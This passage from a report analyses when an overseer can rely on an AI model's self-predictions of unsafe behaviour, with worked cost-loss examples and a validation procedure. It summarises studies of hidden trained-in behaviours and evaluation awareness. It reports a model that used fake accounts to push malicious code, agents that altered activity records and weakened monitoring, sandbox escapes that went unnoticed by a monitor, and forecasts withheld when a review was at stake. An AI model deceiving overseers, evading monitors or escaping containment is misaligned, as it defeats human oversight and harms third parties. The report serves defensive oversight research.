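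The forecasts had positive value only at ratios near the base rate, from 0.63 to 0.72 for men and from 0.75 to 0.81 for women, and their highest value was about 0.1. More accurate forecasts weren't always more valuable. At a ratio just above 0.5, male college graduates lost more by relying on their forecasts than men without a high school diploma did. At that ratio, people who said exactly 50% stop buying protection, and more of the graduates who said 50% went on to need it.

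### A model that warns about its own tasks

Suppose an agent will carry out 1,000 tasks and would act unsafely in 20 of them. Before each task, it predicts whether it will do so. It warns about 30 tasks, including 10 of the 20 unsafe ones. Reviewing a task costs 1 unit and prevents any harm from it.

| | Missed harm costs 40 | Missed harm costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 800 | 2,000 |
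| Review everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Review the 30 tasks with warnings | 430 | 1,030 |
| Review only the 20 unsafe tasks | 20 | 20 |
| Value of the warnings | 0.47 | −0.03 |

If a missed harm costs 40, relying on the warnings costs 30 for reviews and 400 for the ten harms the warnings miss, or 430 in total. Without warnings, the lowest-cost policy is to review nothing, which costs 800. The value of the warnings is therefore (800 − 430)/(800 − 20) = 0.47. If a missed harm costs 100, relying on the warnings costs 1,030. The lowest-cost policy without warnings is then to review everything, which costs 1,000, so the value of the warnings is (1,000 − 1,030)/(1,000 − 20) = −0.03.

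The model's accuracy is the same in both cases. When a missed harm counts as a loss of 40, the model's warnings reduce the overseer's losses by nearly half as much as perfect forecasts would, although its accuracy looks poor. It is wrong about 30 tasks, while a forecaster who never warned would be wrong about only 20.

The warnings are useful when preventing a harm is worth between 3 and 97 reviews. These limits come from the share of tasks that are unsafe, which is one in three with a warning and one in 97 without. If preventing a harm is worth fewer than three reviews, even the tasks with warnings aren't worth reviewing. If it is worth more than 97, every task should be reviewed. In either case the overseer would treat all tasks alike, so the warnings can't help. Self-predictions of this quality are therefore useful for moderate harms but not for catastrophic ones.

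The base rate may also be too easy a benchmark. Suppose the overseer knows that 15 of the 20 unsafe tasks are among the 100 that involve payments. Reviewing those 100 tasks costs 100, and missing the other five unsafe tasks costs 200, at 40 each. The total is 300, compared with 430 for relying on the model's warnings. The overseer would then need to know whether the warnings help distinguish unsafe payment tasks from safe ones.

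### Sending uncertain cases to a person

An overseer without enough reviewers to check every task could send them only the tasks on which the model's confidence is low. This only requires confidence to be lower, on average, on tasks that go wrong, because the overseer can use past results to set the threshold for review.

In Gondil's refusal study, reviewing Claude Sonnet 4.5's less confident forecasts would have caught about two-thirds of its errors, but the same rule would have failed for Llama. An overseer therefore can't assume that a confidence threshold chosen for one model will suit another. The errors were wrong predictions about refusals, and such mistakes aren't necessarily harmful.

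The evidence on longer tasks is weaker. A set of warnings has its highest value when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, and that value is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. In the example with 1,000 tasks, it is 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. Men's survival forecasts had an AUC of 0.58, which corresponds to a highest value of about 0.11 if we assume the bell curves of signal detection theory. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts before it started programming tasks had an AUC of 0.62, which corresponds to about 0.17. Such forecasts could be worth having if asking for them costs almost nothing, but most failures would still reach the user without a review.

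### Hypotheses for auditors

An auditor looking for hidden behaviour doesn't know what to test for, so a model's self-report can help even if it is often wrong. The auditor can test each suggestion and discard the ones that fail.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, developed a method for obtaining such suggestions. They started with versions of Qwen3 14B that had learned a hidden behaviour from extra training. For each version they trained an adapter that made the model describe what it had learned.

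The method first measures what the extra training changed. The researchers ran up to 500 of the training examples through the model and recorded its internal numbers just before it began to reply. They did the same with ordinary prompts and used the difference between the two averages as a pattern representing the learned behaviour. They then trained the adapter on 37 general questions, such as whether there was anything unusual about how the model responded, while pushing the internal numbers towards that pattern. None of the questions mentioned a particular behaviour.

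This push alone could make a model perform the behaviour instead of describing it, for example by replying in French when it should have written "I switch to French". The researchers therefore used 168 pairs of replies to find a second pattern, which separates describing a style from using it, and penalised the model for moving too far towards use. The method failed if they left out the push, the penalty or the ordinary training on the wording of the replies.

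Kutsyk and Zieliński compared their method with Introspection Adapters, an earlier approach that trains one adapter on many models with known hidden behaviours and then applies it to new models. They asked each model 100 questions five times each. Another model judged whether each reply described the hidden behaviour, and a question counted as a hit if at least one of its five replies did. The table shows the seven behaviours and how Introspection Adapters did on each.

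| What the model learned to do | When it does it | Hit rate of the earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Reply entirely in French | After a rare code word | 0.00 |
| Insert French phrases | When the prompt contains a French cue | 1.00 |
| Format replies as a computer terminal session | When the prompt includes a personal aside | 1.00 |
| Phrase replies as requests for cooperation | In word-counting tasks | Near 0 |
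| Give false answers | In trivia, and more widely under certain instructions | 0.08 |
| Give dangerous advice | When the prompt touches on the sea | 0.37 |
| Bring up German nationalism | After training to name former German cities | 0.33 |

The new method had an average hit rate of 0.66 across these seven models and a control with no hidden behaviour, compared with 0.39 for the earlier method. Its hit rate exceeded 0.10 on all eight, while the earlier method's fell below that on three. On four versions of Google's Gemma 4 12B, the new method averaged 0.62. Asking the models without an adapter was much less effective, and those trained on false answers, poisoned recipes and German cities gave no correct reports.

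A hit rate is a generous measure because a question can count as a hit even when most replies to it are wrong. If only 20% of replies were correct, and the replies were independent, 67% of the questions would still count as hits. Incorrect replies can also lead an auditor to look for behaviours that don't exist. In 29% of all replies, the new method confidently described a distinctive behaviour that the model didn't have. The earlier method did so in 59% of replies overall, and in at least 99% of those about the French code word and the requests for cooperation.

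An auditor who can read the training examples can see without an adapter that 30% of them have French replies. The reports are more useful when the model has learned something broader than its examples. The judge classed 420 of 500 replies from the model trained on false trivia answers as broad, such as a statement that it tends to say untrue things. With the earlier method, the judge classed none as broad. But human raters agreed with only about 30% of the judge's "broad" labels. Kutsyk and Zieliński also didn't compare the reports with guesses from an analyst who had read the same training data, so it isn't clear how much the model's own account added.

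One experiment tested whether the reports merely repeat the training data. For the French code word, it used five copies of the model from different points in its training, each fitted with its own adapter. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model still mostly ignored the code word, and rose above 0.50 once the model had learned to respond to it. The training data was the same throughout, so the reports seem to depend on what the model had learned. The experiment covered only one of the seven behaviours.

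The reports identify the behaviour but not what triggers it, and correct reports often came with an invented trigger. An auditor might learn that a model sometimes switches to French, then waste time testing a false trigger, such as a greeting in Spanish. The method also requires access to the model's weights and training data, and the researchers tried it only on behaviours learned by imitation, not by reinforcement learning. Despite these limits, this use of self-predictions has the best support, because the auditor verifies a claim before acting on it. But that support applies only to reports produced through special training, and a model that reports nothing may still have hidden behaviours.

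### "I would not" as reassurance

A company might ask a model whether it would ever leak a customer's data, and treat "I would not" as a reason to skip a test or a review. This use of self-predictions has the least support. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models were biased in their own favour and denied harmful behaviour almost regardless of the situation. Denials that vary so little can't help the company tell which situations are safe.

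In the example with 1,000 tasks, a model that always says "I would not" leads the overseer to review nothing. If the loss from a missed harm is 40, the overseer would have reviewed nothing anyway, so the denials have a value of 0. If the loss is 100, relying on the denials raises the total loss from 1,000 to 2,000, and their value is −1.02. The survival respondents who said 0% did similar damage. A false assurance does the most damage when the burden of protection is small compared with the harm.

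A model can also identify an act as harmful and do it anyway. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

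Those answers were judgements about harm, not forecasts, but an overseer could easily have taken them as assurances. General self-descriptions are no safer to rely on. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares models' agreement with statements about themselves to their behaviour in matching scenarios. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits stronger agreement generally went with less of the behaviour.

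Direct testing can provide reassurance, but it takes many runs. If preventing one harm is worth the effort of 1,000 reviews, skipping a review makes sense only when the chance of harm is below one in 1,000. To be 95% confident of that, researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a harmful act. Denials are so common in models' self-predictions that an admission deserves more attention. Asking takes little effort, and an answer of "I might" gives an overseer reason to test that behaviour first.

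### Predictors that don't ask the model

An overseer with access to a model's internal numbers can forecast its behaviour without asking it anything, as Ashok and May did with their probes. An early warning system based on these probes cut successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) by 91%. The probes also predicted when a model would fail to follow instructions about its output.

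Ashok and May set the probes' confidence threshold using conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. When a probe makes no forecast, the overseer can use a slower check instead. Conformal prediction gives a mathematical guarantee, which a model's stated confidence does not. But the guarantee depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones, and someone inventing a new kind of jailbreak tries to write prompts that differ from them.

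The same probes could often predict the answer a model would reach after reasoning step by step. Stopping the reasoning early in those cases reduced computation by an average of 65% across 27 datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. Ashok and May report that the probes also worked on datasets they weren't trained on, and worked better on larger models. The 91% figure isn't enough to judge the system's value, which also depends on how many harmless requests it stops.

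Companies already use probes to decide what to examine more closely. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), by OpenAI, lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring. The later layers are a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. An agent's self-predicted confidence could also be used to decide which cases to escalate, but probes don't depend on the agent's own account.

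*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches by adding an "observer" role to Qwen3.6 27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights but answers questions about it in the third person, and the researchers reward it only for accuracy. Its training included forecasts of how the assistant would respond to an edited prompt, graded with the Brier score. The researchers also trained the assistant to stay close to its original behaviour, so that the observer wouldn't learn to describe an assistant that training had changed.

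The table shows how well different methods identified behaviour such as sycophancy, lying and cheating on programming tasks, averaged over five evaluations.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Ask the assistant | 0.776 |
| Translate the assistant's internal numbers into words | 0.796 |
| Have a more capable model read the conversation | 0.828 |
| Train the assistant to be honest, then ask it | 0.864 |
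| Train the assistant to describe itself accurately, then ask it | 0.877 |
| Train a separate observer role | 0.907 |

Most of these questions came after the behaviour, so the results measure detection more than prediction. They still suggest that the plain question works poorly and that training can make it much more effective. The paper attributes part of the gain to privileged access, because two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But both also scored below the outside model without that training, so they may have been poor monitors for other reasons.

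Outside monitoring also has problems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers monitors that read an agent's actions or written reasoning. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

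The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning would miss all of the unwritten work.

AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

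These results strengthen the case for several independent sources of warning, and a self-prediction could be one of them, but the results don't make self-predictions any more accurate.

### When the model has a stake in the answer

People in the Health and Retirement Study had nothing to gain by misstating their chances of living to 75, whereas an applicant for life insurance would have a reason to exaggerate them. A model is more like the applicant when its forecast determines whether a person reviews its work or whether a company releases it. If training has given the model goals that a review would obstruct, predicting that it is unlikely to misbehave would serve those goals.

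Such a model could pass an ordinary validation by forecasting accurately on thousands of tasks where it had no reason to mislead, then misreport on the few where it did. In the example with 1,000 tasks, suppose it withheld its 10 correct warnings but still gave the 20 false ones. Relying on its warnings would then cost 820, slightly more than reviewing nothing, although it would have changed its answer on only 1% of tasks.

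There is little direct evidence that models misreport their forecasts strategically. Blandfort and Pawar's attempts to make admissions safer mostly failed to improve the models' answers, which suggests that many wrong forecasts come from ignorance. But some agents have acted against oversight in other ways. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents had tried to alter their own activity records and weaken the monitoring of internal work. In those cases the agents still described what they were doing in their written reasoning, but a model that also hid its reasons would be much harder to catch.

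Researchers could test for misreporting by telling a model in a random half of conversations that a high forecast will trigger a review, and in the other half that nobody will act on the forecast. If the model gave lower forecasts when told about the review but behaved the same in both groups, that would show that the prospect of a review affects its answers. A model that recognises the experiment could defeat it by giving the same low forecast every time.

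A more dependable safeguard is to review some tasks at random, whatever the model forecasts. Suppose the overseer reviews a tenth of the 970 tasks without a warning. These 97 reviews catch one unsafe task on average, so if a missed harm is as bad as 40 reviews, the value of the system falls from 0.47 to 0.40. But the overseer learns how often the model fails to warn of an unsafe task. If the model withheld all its correct warnings, the random reviews would catch about two unsafe tasks per batch instead of one. That difference would be too small to detect in a single batch, but over 20 batches the reviews would catch about 40 unsafe tasks instead of 20.

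Having a separate role make the forecasts, as in the observer study, removes one source of bias, because training never rewards the observer for making the assistant look good. In one conversation, the assistant falsely claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when the user asked, while the observer reported that the assistant hadn't run it. But both roles use the same weights, so a goal strong enough to affect the assistant's answers could also affect the observer's.

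### Behaviour under test

Validation compares forecasts with measured behaviour, so it is unreliable if the model behaves differently when researchers measure it. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

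A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to capturing such a change. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

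A model may behave better than usual when it expects to be graded. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much this explains the better conduct of models newer than Mythos 5, which could also be due to improved training. But a model may also behave worse because it thinks the situation isn't real. In simulations run by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful acts as evidence of misalignment even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

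Suppose a model acts unsafely in 1% of test runs, forecasts 1%, and then acts unsafely in 5% of real tasks. Its forecast would pass every measure of accuracy on the test runs. If each missed harm counts as a loss of 40 and each review as a loss of 1, an overseer who trusted the forecast would review nothing and expect to lose 400 per 1,000 tasks. They would actually lose 2,000, twice the loss from reviewing everything.

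Researchers can't solve this by using only the runs in which the model didn't think about tests. If the model thinks about tests in 96% of runs, only 40 of 1,000 runs remain. At a 2% rate of unsafe behaviour, researchers would expect less than one unsafe act among them. Those 40 runs may also be unusual in other ways. Records of ordinary use are a better source of outcomes because the model has more reason to think its actions are real, but someone still has to find the unsafe acts in them.

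### A validation procedure

An overseer who wants to use a model's self-predictions could validate them as follows.

1. Write down the behaviour, the model version, its settings and tools, and the situations that the forecast covers. "Will you act unsafely?" is too vague to score. "In what share of refund requests will you pay more than the policy allows?" has an answer that records can show.

2. Decide what each possible forecast would lead to, and estimate the cost of a review and of a missed harm. If no answer would change the decision, there is no reason to collect forecasts.

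3. Define the outcome and have two judges, who haven't seen the forecasts, label the same sample of behaviour. Settle what counts in the doubtful cases before scoring anything.

4. Draw the situations from the intended use and divide them into a practice set and a final set. Keep close variants of a situation in the same set, and record the expected results in advance.

5. Collect the forecasts before the model does the tasks, in separate conversations. Repeat some questions in different words, and ask the generic-agent question with the same information.

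6. Run each task in a new conversation, several times if possible, and estimate the noise ceiling. Continue until there are enough unsafe outcomes, not just enough runs. If a model warned about 10 of 20 unsafe tasks, its true hit rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

7. Build the best forecast that doesn't use the model's answers. Start with the base rate and the type of task, then add the cross-model mean, the forecast of another capable model and, where the developer allows it, a probe.

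8. Use the practice set to correct the self-predictions, choose the threshold for a warning and decide how much weight to give each forecast. Then fix these choices and score the final set once. Report the Brier score, calibration and AUC, and calculate the value with the outside forecast in place of the base rate. Continue only if adding the self-predictions lowers the expected cost by more than chance could explain.

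9. Repeat part of the test with different consequences attached to the answers, and compare the test results with records of ordinary use. If either the forecasts or the behaviour change, treat the score from step 8 as an upper limit.

10. Begin with tasks where a missed harm would be small. Keep reviewing a random share of the tasks without warnings, and stop relying on the forecasts if unsafe acts turn up more often than the final set implied.

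11. Retest after every change to the model's weights, instructions, tools or monitoring, starting with the situations where an error would cost most. Until the new results are in, rely on direct checks and on outside forecasts that still hold for the new version.
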